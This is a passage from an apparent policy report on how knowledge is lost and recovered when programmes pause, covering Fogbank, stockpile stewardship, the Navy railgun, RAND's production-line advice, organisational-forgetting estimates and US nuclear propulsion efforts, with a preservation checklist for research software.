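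This differs from the problem MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, in which a skilled worker cannot explain a technique but can still demonstrate it. If the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s never noticed that their process depended on the impurity, they could not have demonstrated its role, and neither fuller records nor interviews would have captured it.

A competing explanation is that Fogbank was mainly a failure of management. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, argues that restarting production only needed proper emphasis. It adds that supporters of a new warhead had used the loss of Fogbank, among other things, to claim that refurbishing old ones could not work for long. GAO, which was not campaigning for anything, also blamed management and pointed out that the factory's late start matched the warhead's delay almost exactly.

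The dates support much of this. NNSA expected relearning to take two years. The factory opened in about the spring of 2006, and NNSA had a certified process in 2008, so relearning seems to have taken roughly as long as planned. NNSA needed those two years because knowledge had been lost, but the warhead was probably late because of poor management, including the decision to take money from the pilot plant.

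Fogbank is also a poor test of whether complete records would have been enough, because its records were so sparse. NNSA also failed to use one relevant record that it did have. After refurbishing an earlier warhead, the W87, its staff had warned in a list of lessons against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

### Keeping skills alive without full tests

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. With no new warheads to design and test, its designers lost most of the work that had trained them, but the country still wanted the weapons and the expertise. Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Energy to set up stockpile stewardship, a programme for maintaining the weapons without nuclear tests. The programme is probably the most expensive attempt any government has made to preserve a skill after the main activity that sustained it had ended.

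Stewardship gives people other work that calls on similar judgement. Designers run simulations and compare the results with data from old tests. Experimenters study how materials and mock components behave without a nuclear explosion. Factories and laboratories refurbish warheads to last another 20 to 30 years, which means making parts or finding substitutes, and deciding whether the differences matter.

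Some of this practice is infrequent. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) reports that staff resumed one kind of plutonium experiment in September 2025, having last done it in 2007. The lead scientist had worked towards it since 2016. Another experiment took eight years to complete. People learn from projects like these, but a young scientist will see few of them in a career.

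GAO found that one early refurbishment, of the W87, ran about two years late and more than $300 million over its expected cost, partly because NNSA was restarting run-down factories and training new technicians. NNSA finished the next one, the B61 bomb, on schedule, but it refurbished fewer than a third of the bombs it had planned, at nearly twice the cost each. It also relied on material taken from retired bombs, because it no longer made that material and could not produce a substitute. Reusing the material gave its factories no practice in making it. GAO attributed many of the problems in the two refurbishments to bad scheduling and weak oversight.

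An older and more serious doubt comes from a voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years. People who had worked through it told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff came to trust their computer programs more as the pause went on, especially once some of the senior people had left. Staff had no way of finding out that they were wrong until testing resumed and one test showed that designers had severely underestimated an effect of ageing. This cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

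The same worry came up in 1993, when 22 leading current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future. One predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, particularly their own designs. The speaker added that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons altogether. The record of the meeting shows no disagreement. Even experts in a threatened field could see a case for closing it rather than continuing it in a form they did not trust.

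The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) found laboratories training a new generation to maintain weapons it could not test. Even a new glue in an old weapon could frighten a design team. That caution may be a good sign, since it suggests people still knew the limits of their knowledge.

Stewardship has at least kept a working community together. Los Alamos is now designing the W93, which it calls the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. A defence official quoted by The War Zone said the warhead will draw on designs the country has already tested. So designers have kept enough skill to begin adapting proven work. It is much less clear whether they could produce an entirely new design, and they may not be able to find out without a full test.

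### What each way of preserving know-how can keep

Written records preserve designs, measurements, results and sometimes the reasons for decisions. They can be very thorough. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores still in American weapons before production ended in 1989, and it documented everything, according to *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020). Los Alamos is making cores again and uses those records. The head of its weapons data division says they lead to better-informed decisions, which is plausible, but he has an interest in saying so because he runs the archive.

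Even written records can be hard to find. Los Alamos National Laboratory holds millions of documents from eight decades, and its staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue them. They have built an AI search tool, Terrier, that covers more than two million documents and returns those relevant to a question. Terrier makes the laboratory's institutional memory much more usable, but it cannot recover what nobody recorded. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, says a good deal went unrecorded because people in his day were too busy to write things down. Knowledge "went from one brain to another", and some of it disappeared when testing stopped.

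Interviews can recover part of what the documents leave out, especially why people chose one approach and rejected another. Over eight years, Los Alamos has made more than 100 video recordings of its staff, many of them close to retirement. Interviews are cheap, and a programme that is about to close can do them in its last few weeks. The British manual shows their limits. It was in effect a long interview with more than 20 well-informed people soon after the event, and it explained clearly what they had built but only patchily how to make it. An interviewer also has to know what to ask, and the most useful questions may occur to someone only years later, while trying to repeat the work.

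Apprenticeship passes on judgement, because the learner can watch an expert deal with a problem neither of them expected, but it is slow. At Los Alamos, 10 to 15 people at a time take a three-year course in weapons science, for up to 20 hours a week alongside their jobs. One physicist there says a newcomer to weapons design needs five to ten years to become truly productive. MacKenzie and Spinardi heard almost the same figures around 1990, so better computers and decades of extra documentation do not seem to have shortened the training much.

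Apprenticeship also depends on having teachers who have done the work. A designer who started at 27 in 1982 had ten years' experience when underground tests ended, and would be about 71 now. Most of today's teachers must have learned much of their craft without full tests.

Continued practice keeps the skills that people cannot describe and helps them notice their mistakes. A small amount can help. At the Fogbank pilot plant, staff learned things from a little work that they had not learned from the records. But practice costs money every year, and nobody may need the results for a long time. Keeping one assembly plant ready during the Fogbank delay cost $24 million, and NNSA knew that it would need the plant within months. A funder that has stopped a programme for good, or expects to, could reasonably pay only for the records and the interviews.

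## Prototypes, test sites and records: what survives a shutdown

Equipment is easier to keep than know-how, because people retire or take other jobs. But equipment may be of little use if nobody remembers how to run it, or if the programme stopped before solving its main technical problem. The US Navy stopped developing a railgun in 2021 but kept the prototype and has fired it since, which is some evidence that a prototype can stay usable after a shutdown.

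### The Navy railgun

The Navy began developing its electrically powered railgun in 2005, at first to support Marines fighting ashore, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2021). Later the Navy realised that the gun might also shoot down missiles. A warship could carry hundreds of railgun projectiles, but it carries at most several dozen defensive missiles, which cost from several hundred thousand to a few million dollars each.

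By 2017 the Navy had fired railgun rounds on land at about six times the speed of sound. But the barrel wore out after 12 to 24 shots, compared with about 600 for an ordinary gun, according to Military Times. The other unsolved problem was a low rate of fire, which NavWeaps' reference page *WNUS Rail Gun* lists alongside barrel life. A Navy environmental review gave the charging time as two minutes. The Navy had planned to fire the gun from a ship in 2016, but kept postponing the test and never held it.

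In 2019 the Navy moved its railgun prototype from its laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico (*Navy's Railgun Now Undergoing Tests In New Mexico*, from the defence news site The War Zone, 2019). Staff had to install the mount, gun, power controls and displays and connect them to the range's systems, which John Winstead, the site manager, called a large effort. On 15 May they fired four rounds, and the checks went so well that they took two days instead of three. That February, Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, had said the railgun was too great a weapon to abandon. He also called the slow programme a case study in how innovation "maybe shouldn't happen".

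Two years later the Navy requested no more money for the railgun, a decision it called a pause. An analyst quoted by The Independent estimated that the Navy had spent about $500 million. *The Navy Finally Pulls the Plug on the Railgun* (2021) reproduces the Navy's explanation that budgets were tight, the gun was hard to integrate with a ship's combat system, and other weapons were maturing. Only the difficulty of integration is a direct criticism of the gun.

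In its budget papers, the Navy promised to document and preserve what the railgun programme had learned, and to arrange the hardware "to facilitate potential future use". TWZ's *The Navy's Railgun Looks Like It's Finally Facing The Axe* (2021) found these promises in a passage on the $20 million that Congress had added to the programme's last budget, on top of the $9.5 million the Navy had requested. So Congress seems to have paid for at least part of an orderly shutdown while the programme still had staff to carry it out.

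In 2022 the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, which had first tested the railgun, announced that it was giving three of the gun's 12,800-pound capacitor modules to Texas Tech and the University of Maryland (NSWC Dahlgren Division, 2022). It also sent one of its five battery-charging containers to the University of Texas at Arlington. Dahlgren wanted the space for newer weapons, and the universities wanted the equipment for research and teaching. The modules were early proof-of-concept units, so White Sands may never have needed them.

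A spin-off can lose its funding along with the programme it came from. Ordinary naval guns and army howitzers could already fire the railgun's projectile at lower speeds, and in a 2020 test a howitzer used it to shoot down a drone standing in for a cruise missile. But the budget that stopped the railgun also included a proposal to suspend the Navy's work on the projectile.

### Firing the gun again

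White Sands fired a railgun in February 2022, just after the pause took effect. McMahon's *White Sands Detachment Broadens Reach to Keep Pace with Navy's Weapons Testing* (2023) reports that the site's director described the shot as the longest ever. In February 2025, staff from White Sands and Dahlgren fired a railgun again over three days to collect data on high-velocity firing for an office that helps develop hypersonic weapons, according to *Year in Review 2025* by the Port Hueneme division of NAVSEA, the Navy command in charge of ships and their weapons. TWZ's *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years* (2026) suggests that the staff may have been using the gun for other research rather than to improve the gun itself.

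The 2025 firing is good evidence that the prototype still worked to some degree three years after the Navy stopped developing it, but it does not show that anyone had solved the barrel problem. The division's review does not give the number of rounds fired, and a three-day test could easily stay within the life of one barrel.

The firing also does not show whether the gun's design team at BAE Systems, the main contractor, was still together. Some of the test staff did stay, including Winstead, who had worked at White Sands for more than 40 years and was still an adviser there in 2023. But a restart would need a better barrel, and people who can operate the gun safely cannot necessarily design one.

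The Port Hueneme review gives more detail about another prototype, a one-of-a-kind laser weapon. In March 2025 the Pentagon asked for it to take part in an exercise that September. Staff worked to restore its critical functions, and it shot down four drones at the exercise. Six months is a short time for such a job, but the Navy had kept developing other lasers, so people with relevant skills were probably easy to find.

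In December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of battleship, with one railgun planned for each ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump* (2025). It is unclear whether the Navy would resume work on the prototype at White Sands or pay for a new design. General Atomics, which built a rival prototype for the earlier programme, has said it would like to help arm the ships.

The House Armed Services Committee's published version of the 2027 defence policy bill would forbid the Navy to sign a contract to build the first ship until the Navy secretary certifies that the planned weapons are mature enough. The full House then passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. The Navy hopes to start building in 2028. If the condition becomes law and the ship keeps its railgun, the Navy would have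 about two years to solve a problem that it did not solve in 16 years.

The ship may not survive that long. *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that members of both parties were already resisting it before the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed cutting nearly $1.84 billion for the ship, which would leave $80 million for design studies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Cuts Navy Shipbuilding and Battleship Funds* (2026). Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, told Airforce Technology's *US midterms* that the two sides might agree to stretch the programme out until a later president cancels it. The railgun could therefore lose its new sponsor before a restart has properly begun.

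Japan kept working on its own railgun while the United States paused. In 2025 it fired one from a ship at a real target vessel, the first known case according to TWZ. Japanese officials met the US Navy in 2024 to discuss using the earlier American work, so some of what the Navy learned may have survived in Japan's programme.

The comparison favours continuity only weakly, because Japan's gun is still a prototype and its success at sea does not show whether four more years of American money would have produced a durable barrel. If the Navy restarts, it may be able to learn from tests that Japan paid for, in which case the pause will have saved some money as well as delaying the work.

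### RAND's advice on closing a production line

At the end of the Cold War, the armed services were about to close many weapons production lines, some of which they might need again. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993), a RAND study for the Pentagon, gave detailed advice on planned shutdowns. It found that manufacturers had usually closed lines as quickly and cheaply as possible. Some had a reason to prevent an old line from ever reopening, because it might compete with their next product.

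Birkler and colleagues started from the assumption that almost none of the people now doing the work would be available for a restart. At a workshop in March 1992, they and the main aircraft manufacturers drew up a list of 40 things worth keeping. They classed 26 of these as required even if a restart was unlikely, and the rest as optional. The main items were:

| | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
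| Engineering | Drawings, source code, test procedures and results, engineering analyses | Updated drawings, mock-ups, test articles, integration laboratory |
| Tools and manufacturing | Assembly tools, master gauges, unique machine tools, special test equipment, build plans, parts lists | Job descriptions and films, machine accessories, organisation charts |
| Materials | Bill of materials, suppliers and alternative suppliers, sources of critical materials | Stocks of materials that take long to obtain |
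| Quality | Test procedures, inspection records | Records of defects |
| Other | Contracts, cost records | List of key people, lessons learned, buildings |

Master gauges are reference objects that workers use to check that tools and parts have the right dimensions. Master gauges, assembly tools and unique machine tools are the only required items that are relatively expensive to store. Keeping an item almost always costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and at most a few million.

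Films, lessons learned and the names of key people are in the optional column, which is surprising given how much weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. Birkler and colleagues did recommend filming the work and interviewing key staff, partly so that their successors could train from the results. The manufacturers may have cared less because they expected to go on building other aircraft, so their workers would keep the general skills and need to relearn only the details of one model.

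According to the study, a restart could be much harder if a whole industry declined and its skilled workers dispersed. The specialists in a research field of a few dozen people could disperse just as easily, so interviews and films probably belong among the required items for such a field.

Birkler and colleagues heard from manufacturers that bought-in parts and materials could make up 60 to 80% of a modern weapon. They therefore treat purchasing as perhaps the most important area to deal with at shutdown. They advise the closing team to review the purchased items with critical suppliers and identify which are likely to disappear from the market, so that the government can support a supplier or plan for a substitute. They also advise keeping copies of the documents in more than one place, because companies reorganise and lose things.

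Storage has its own problems, which staff at Army ammunition plants know well because the plants often stop and restart production. Idle machines tended to break down even with regular maintenance. Safety rules changed and suppliers closed. Workers had sometimes changed a process under a special waiver, and nobody had updated the specification. The Army could find no one who had ever run the production line for one naval shell, last made in the 1950s.

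### Who pays, and when

A manufacturer has little reason to preserve a production line that it may never use again. Stored tools take up floor space, and without a current contract the company has nobody to charge for storing them. Birkler and colleagues therefore wanted the government to pay for preservation as part of its last production contract. They noted that this can cost less than disposing of the tools under government rules.

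Rockwell, the manufacturer of the B-1 bomber, spent about $10 million of its own money storing special tools from the original version. By its own estimate, this saved about $1 billion when production resumed. Rockwell's decision to pay suggests that it saw a real chance of a restart, so this case is weak evidence about programmes with poor prospects.

Planning should begin no later than the last production order, because some suppliers finish their part of the work years before the final delivery. One large aerospace company assigned 50 to 75 people to preservation for about 18 months, and another 25 to follow the last unit through the factory. They filmed critical operations, wrote down every difference between the official plans and what workers did, and asked production workers what they would want to pass on. This is a good way to record unwritten know-how that somebody is aware of,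 but it would probably not have caught the impurity in Fogbank.

Birkler and colleagues wanted the government to do this only for some weapons. They screened 115 systems by asking whether production was ending, whether the country might need more than it had planned to buy, and whether something else could do the job. Only 35 passed, and they advised against spending even modest extra sums on systems whose production was unlikely to restart.

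The advice is largely untested, because the aircraft manufacturers in the study had taken very few special steps when they closed their production lines. Their restarts were still much cheaper than the original production. The list is the opinion of experts whose companies stood to gain if the government paid for storage.

### Warm lines and low-rate production

A funder can also keep a production line ready without using it. Birkler and colleagues define a "warm" line as one with every tool and machine still in place in the original factory, and only a caretaker staff. Critical suppliers have to do the same unless they have other work that uses the same equipment. A warm line saves the time needed to rebuild the factory, but restarting it still takes time to hire and train people, because the production workers have gone.

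Low-rate production also keeps the workers, but it is expensive because factories designed for large volumes are inefficient at small ones. The study uses an estimate of about $1 billion to return closed M-1 tank plants to full production. The lowest rate that might keep the plants open was about ten tanks a month at $5 million each. At $50 million a month, the government would spend $1 billion in 20 months on tanks it did not currently need.

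Birkler and colleagues estimate from rough calculations like this one that the break-even point is between one and two years. If the gap is likely to be longer, closing the line completely is cheaper, provided the government pays for proper preservation and keeps a small team on.

The exception is when a restart would take too long. Parts for a ship's nuclear reactor are so specialised that training and qualifying new staff could take several years. Building the ship takes roughly five more, so the first ship might be delivered ten years or more after the decision to restart. A government that could not accept that delay might reasonably pay for low-rate production in the meantime.

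The break-even point is probably later for research. A small research team keeps producing new results, which are worth more than surplus tanks, and it rarely has a large factory standing half idle. This argument holds only if the team is big enough to make progress. If it is not, the funder is paying mainly to keep people available, and should compare that cost with the cost of hiring again later.

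After 2021, the railgun was somewhere between storage and a warm line. The staff at White Sands had other weapons to test, so they were still there when another office wanted to use the gun. Sharing people and equipment this way costs a stopped programme little. But it preserves only what the other users need, and the railgun's other users did not need a longer-lasting barrel.

### A checklist for software-based research

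Much research, including most AI safety research, now produces software instead of machines. RAND's list includes source code, but this meant the software in weapons and test equipment. Applying the list to research software is an inference beyond the RAND study, and it has been tested even less than the original list, for which aircraft restarts provide limited evidence.

| What to keep | Closest items on RAND's list | What this means in practice |
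|---|---|---|
| Code with its dependencies | Source code, parts lists, suppliers | The code, copies of the outside software it uses, and the settings behind each result |
| Datasets | Materials and their sources | The data, the steps used to clean it, and permission to go on using it |
| Trained models | Special tools, test articles | The final model and versions saved during training |
| Test environments | Test procedures, test equipment, master gauges | The tasks, simulators and scoring code, with reference results |
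| Failed results | Records of defects, lessons learned | What the team tried, what happened and why it gave up |
| Access to computing | Buildings, machine tools | A promise of computing time and a description of the hardware needed |

Research code usually relies on many packages that other people write and change. After a few years the code may no longer run, or may give different answers. Storing exact copies of the packages prevents most of these problems. But a team cannot store a commercial AI model that it reaches only through a company's online service, and once the company retires the model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. A team that expects an interruption therefore has a reason to work on models whose files it can keep.

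Trained models are often cheap to store and expensive to make again. A model with seven billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Researchers in developmental interpretability might want a thousand versions saved during training, which would take up 14 terabytes. Storing them costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Replacing them would mean repeating the whole training run. A team that has deliberately trained a model to behave dangerously also has to decide who may have a copy.

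Test environments should come with reference results so that a new team can rerun the old tests on the old model and compare the scores. If the scores differ, something in the code, data or equipment has changed, and the team can find the fault before starting new work.

Records of failed results, which RAND lists as optional, should probably be required. Aircraft manufacturers could treat defect records as optional because they already had an aircraft that flew. A research programme that stops early has no finished product, and its failures may be most of what it has learned. Anyone restarting the railgun programme would want to know which barrel designs had worn out and how quickly. Researchers get little credit for writing up failures and will be looking for new jobs as the money runs out, so a funder that wants these records has to pay for the time to write them.

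A funder cannot store computing time, only promise to provide it later. This matters less than it would for a unique machine tool, because newer chips can usually do the same calculations at lower cost, although someone may have to adapt the old code to them.

Birkler and colleagues wanted an entirely new group to be able to pick up the work with as little confusion as possible. A software team can test this before it closes much more easily than an aircraft factory can. The team gives an outsider the archive and a clean computer and asks them to reproduce the main result. When the outsider gets stuck, the people who know the answer are still there to add it to the archive. The exercise might cost a few weeks' salary, and it makes sense to do it during the final grant.

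How much is worth preserving depends partly on how soon the work will become obsolete. The RAND study recommends that the Pentagon ask, before any restart, whether the new weapons would stay useful for long enough. AI research may have a short useful life. Tests built around the weaknesses of one generation of models could be worthless five years later, while a mathematical result or a general theory of training might last much longer. A funder could keep the code, data and failed results of almost every programme, because keeping them costs so little, and pay for long handovers and guaranteed computing time only where the work is likely to stay relevant.

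## What it takes to start again

The difficulty of restarting a programme depends heavily on how far the work had got when it stopped. If a factory was already producing a working aircraft, the new team has to bring back people, tools and suppliers, but it knows that the design works. If the funder stopped a research programme before anyone had a working design, the new team also has to solve the remaining problems, and by then its sponsor may want something different.

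### Restarting a finished design

The most detailed figures come from the same RAND study that gave the advice on planned shutdowns. Birkler and colleagues gathered records of 11 aviation programmes, mostly aeroplanes but including helicopters and one missile. Manufacturers had stopped and restarted seven of them and had seriously considered restarting the other four. The researchers then compared the labour that went into the first aircraft of the restarted run with the labour that had gone into the very first one:

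| Type of labour | Restart as a share of the original | Range | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 52% | 29–82% | 10 |
| Quality checks | 52% | 35–74% | 4 |
| Tooling | 40% | 18–55% | 3 |
| Engineering | 29% | 6–53% | 3 |

The study's summary gives 20% for engineering, but the three cases behind that figure are 6%, 28% and 53%, which average 29%. With so few cases and such wide ranges, the averages are only a rough guide to the cost of any one restart.

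Manufacturers also do some work only once for each programme, such as designing the aircraft and setting up the production line. A restart needed about 10% as much of this one-off labour as the original programme. That figure is based on two aircraft, the C-5 transport and the S-3 Navy submarine hunter. The C-5's hours come from an actual restart, but the S-3's come only from proposals. In both cases, the manufacturer had kept making spare parts and doing maintenance after production ended.

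Restarted programmes took about one or two years less than the originals to get from a signed contract to a first delivery, but large aircraft still took around three years. Birkler and colleagues thought the true saving was bigger, because mechanics, manuals and spare parts already exist for an aircraft in service. A new aircraft could take ten years to develop.

Manufacturers told the researchers that restarts went more smoothly because most of the mistakes in the tools had already been found and fixed. In the original programmes, engineering drawings had nearly always arrived late or incomplete, which led to these mistakes and then to parts that were hard to make or did not fit together.

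Aircraft take less labour to build as workers repeat the job, but this learning was slower after a restart. Each doubling of the number built cut production labour by an average of 20% in the original runs, but by only 12% after a restart.

The slower rate of learning that Birkler and colleagues measured after a restart may mostly be the result of a head start rather than a penalty. If the first original aircraft took 100 hours, the first restarted one would take 52 on the study's averages, about the same as the eighth original. The hundredth restarted aircraft would take about 22 hours at the slower rate, and also about 22 hours if the workers had carried on from the eighth original at the original rate. The workers seem to have rejoined the old learning curve near its beginning, after the quickest gains but long before the point where production had stopped.

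The main caveat is that all the restarts took place while the American aircraft industry was large and busy, so manufacturers could hire workers who were already trained or easy to train. Birkler and colleagues had no data on restarts without such workers, or without the original manufacturer. They pointed out, though, that if a generation of skilled workers had dispersed, developing a new aircraft might be even harder than restarting an old one.

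The B-1 bomber was an intermediate case. The government cancelled it in 1977, when prototypes were flying but full production had not begun, and revived it in 1981 with much of the development still to do. Birkler and colleagues left it out of their main labour comparison for that reason. But the time from the restart contract to the first delivery was similar to that of the other programmes. Rockwell had kept the special tools, and the gap was only four years. Under those conditions, a programme can stop before its design is finished and still restart fairly quickly.

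### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to measure how quickly a manufacturer loses its experience when production slows or stops. They call this organisational forgetting, and the standard model of it is a single line:

K(t) = r × K(t−1) + q(t)

- K(t) is the organisation's stock of usable experience at the end of month t, counted in units of output, such as ships.
- K(t−1) is the stock one month earlier.
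- r is the share of that earlier stock that is still useful, a number between 0 and 1. If r is 1, the organisation forgets nothing.
- q(t) is the number of units it makes during month t. In this model an organisation can gain experience only by producing.

If production stops, q(t) is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every month. After n months, the share left is rⁿ.

Argote, Beckman and Epple applied this model in 1990 to the American shipyards that built cargo ships during the Second World War. They found that the yards lost 15 to 25% of their knowledge a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay that quotes the researcher César Hidalgo. That puts r between 0.75 and 0.85.

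Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, restudied the same shipyards using better data from the US National Archives, which let him account for changes in the mix of ships. He found much slower forgetting and concluded that the rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6% a month. Thompson tried several forms of the learning curve, which may explain the difference. His work is best read as putting the loss between zero and about 6% a month.

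In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed gave him the labour hours for each of the 250 aircraft. The hours fell to about a sixth of the starting figure by the 112th aircraft, as the ordinary theory of learning would predict, but then rose again. Airlines' orders had been erratic, and Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. Allowing for forgetting reduced the variation that Benkard's model could not explain by more than three-quarters. His preferred estimate is that Lockheed lost 4% of its accumulated experience each month.

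The estimates give very different answers for a programme that stops for two years:

| Estimate | Value of r | Experience left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, high loss | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, low loss | 0.85 | 2% |
| Thompson, highest loss Hidalgo gives | 0.94 | 23% |
| Benkard | 0.96 | 38% |
| Thompson, no loss | 1 | 100% |

Benkard estimated that doubling Lockheed's experience cut the labour for each aircraft by 35 to 40%. On those figures, a manufacturer that lost 62% of its experience during a two-year stop would need about twice as much labour for its next aircraft as for the last one before the stop. That is expensive, but far less labour than starting from scratch would take.

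The lowest value of r, 0.75, is hard to believe. A yard's stock of experience stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly output. For a yard that builds ten ships a month, an r of 0.75 means this happens at 40 ships, or four months' work, however many hundreds of ships the yard has built. With r at 0.96, it happens at 250 ships.

Even Benkard's estimate may be too pessimistic for other organisations. Lockheed's union contract gave senior workers the right to move into other jobs when the company hired or laid people off, and a single vacancy could set off as many as ten moves. Each person who moved had to learn a new job, so the contract probably caused some of the 4% monthly loss.

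Other economists think that much of what Benkard measured had causes other than forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a reply by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists for Lockheed's rival, McDonnell Douglas. They looked at strikes, which stop the usual workers from practising. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, both at Lockheed and on McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 airliner. When they also allowed for parts shortages, they found that forgetting played a much smaller role.

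The strikes are an imperfect test, because managers kept working on the production line and so stayed in practice. The economists also had no records of Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Their objection is still serious, because a factory that speeds up after a slump is likely to run short of both parts and experienced workers, and both shortages make each aircraft take longer to build.

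The RAND restarts are also hard to reconcile with a constant monthly loss of experience. Lockheed restarted C-5 production after about 12 years. A loss of 4% a month would have left it with 0.3% of its experience, yet the restart cost far less than the original programme. Manufacturers told Birkler and colleagues that any forgetting happened in the first year or two. In the data, the length of the gap did not help predict the labour on each aircraft, but it mattered when the researchers included one-off costs. They rejected models that use only the length of the gap.

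This is probably because organisations hold several kinds of knowledge that last for different lengths of time. Workers lose speed within months, but a correct drawing or a well-made tool can be as useful after 12 years as after one. Benkard's model treats all this knowledge as a single stock. It is also based on a factory that slowed down but never fully stopped, so the evidence behind it does not cover long closures.

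### Why research may forget differently

A research team does not make the same thing 250 times, so there is no obvious way to count its experience or to estimate r. The nearest comparison is probably other professional work done project by project. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of records from a firm of architectural engineers and found almost no loss of knowledge. Engineers at such a firm write down much of what they decide, as researchers do. But the firm was working throughout, so the result does not show what would have happened if it had closed and its staff had left.

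When a research programme pauses, it may lose more knowledge through staff leaving than through the remaining staff forgetting. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two effects by following individual ambulance crew members in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Staff turnover accounted for about twice as much of the ambulance companies' forgetting as the decline in individual skills. If research teams were similar, a funder could avoid about two-thirds of the loss by keeping the team together through a pause, even if the team worked on something else.

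Research teams may differ from ambulance crews, which have high turnover. David and Brachet cite earlier findings that people lose speed sooner than accuracy and that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Speed matters a great deal in an ambulance or on a production line, but a mathematician who has become slow at a familiar type of proof may need only a few weeks to recover.

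A small research team can lose knowledge more suddenly than a factory. Lockheed had thousands of workers, so a steady percentage describes its loss of knowledge reasonably well. If only two of a team's six members understand its main experiment and both leave in the same month, the team loses nearly all of that knowledge at once.

How much knowledge survives a break also depends on where it is held. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, a study of suppliers' efforts to improve quality, found that improvements built into technology faded less than those that depended on routines or people. Working research software can preserve knowledge in the same way, provided somebody can still run it.

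A research field also keeps developing while a programme is stopped. This can make a restart cheaper, because the new team may find better instruments and published answers to some of the programme's old questions, but it can also make the old work irrelevant. The forgetting model includes neither effect, and over a ten-year gap these effects may matter more than anything the team forgets.

Finally, knowledge is less useful when the goal changes, even slightly. Lockheed introduced a version of the L-1011 with a shorter body, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold. It built both versions in the same plants at the same time, yet Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience from one carried over to the other. He regarded that as an upper limit on how much would carry over between two different aircraft. New sponsors of a research programme often want a much bigger change than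 this.

### Four attempts at nuclear propulsion

The United States has started and stopped four large programmes to propel spacecraft with nuclear reactors. None of them produced an engine that flew.

NERVA was the first and most successful. A nuclear thermal rocket pumps hydrogen through a very hot reactor and out of a nozzle, and gets roughly twice as much push from each kilogram of propellant as the best chemical engine. Los Alamos began developing suitable reactors in 1955, and NERVA began in 1961 to turn them into an engine for spaceflight. Engineers ran about 20 reactors in the Nevada desert, and in 1969 they started one nearly complete engine 28 times.

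By then NERVA was losing its purpose. NASA had stopped ordering the Saturn V, the rocket meant to carry the engine into space, and the government did not want to pay for an expedition to Mars. It ended NERVA in 1973, after spending about $1.4 billion on the reactors and the engine.

The Pentagon's missile defence office secretly restarted work on nuclear rockets in 1987, 14 years after NERVA ended. The programme later moved to the Air Force and became known as Space Nuclear Thermal Propulsion. It inherited NERVA's published results, including findings on how hot hydrogen damages reactor fuel. But the Pentagon wanted a small engine that could accelerate very quickly to intercept missiles, so the designers chose a different type of reactor, packed with tiny particles of fuel, and had to develop that fuel from the beginning.

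The new team also needed a new test site. NERVA's engineers had released exhaust containing some radioactive material into the open air, which regulators would no longer accept. The team tested fuel and components but never ran a complete engine. The Air Force ended the programme in early 1994, when the Soviet missiles that had justified it were much less of a worry.

NASA's Prometheus, which ran from 2003 to 2006, aimed to send a spacecraft to the icy moons of Jupiter. The spacecraft would have used nuclear-electric propulsion, in which a reactor generates electricity for a thruster that pushes gently for years. NERVA's engine was therefore little help, although NASA did have recent experience with electric thrusters. The organisation that builds the US Navy's reactors began a new design, and engineers tested thrusters on the ground. Then NASA's priority became returning astronauts to the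 Moon. Prometheus received roughly $100 million in its last year, and most of it went on closing contracts.

The fourth programme, DRACO, returned to the thermal rocket. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began it in 2020 with $10 million (Breaking Defense, *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more*). NASA was already working on similar engines, and in 2023 the two agencies became partners, with NASA responsible for the engine and DARPA for the spacecraft. This gave DRACO a team with current experience, in addition to NERVA's records.

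DRACO still needed a different fuel from NERVA, which had used uranium close to weapons grade. DRACO's uranium was to be between 5 and 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. This fuel is safer to handle and harder to turn into a bomb, but it requires a different reactor core. A test site that could capture the exhaust would have been expensive, so DARPA planned to run the engine at full power for the first time in orbit, in 2027. It cancelled DRACO in 2025, before the engine had been run.

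Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, gave two reasons for cancelling DRACO. When the programme began, launches were expensive, so an engine that needed less propellant would have saved a lot of money. Launch prices then fell sharply, mainly because of SpaceX, and DARPA expected them to fall further. Studies by NASA and others had also suggested that nuclear-electric propulsion would probably be better in the long run.

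An invented example shows how much the price of a launch matters. Suppose a Mars mission needs 100 tonnes of propellant and a nuclear engine would halve that. If launching a kilogram costs $10,000, the engine saves $500 million per mission, and a $2 billion development programme pays for itself after four missions. At $1,500 per kilogram, the engine saves $75 million per mission, and the programme needs 27 missions to pay for itself. Few people expect that many missions to Mars in the near future.

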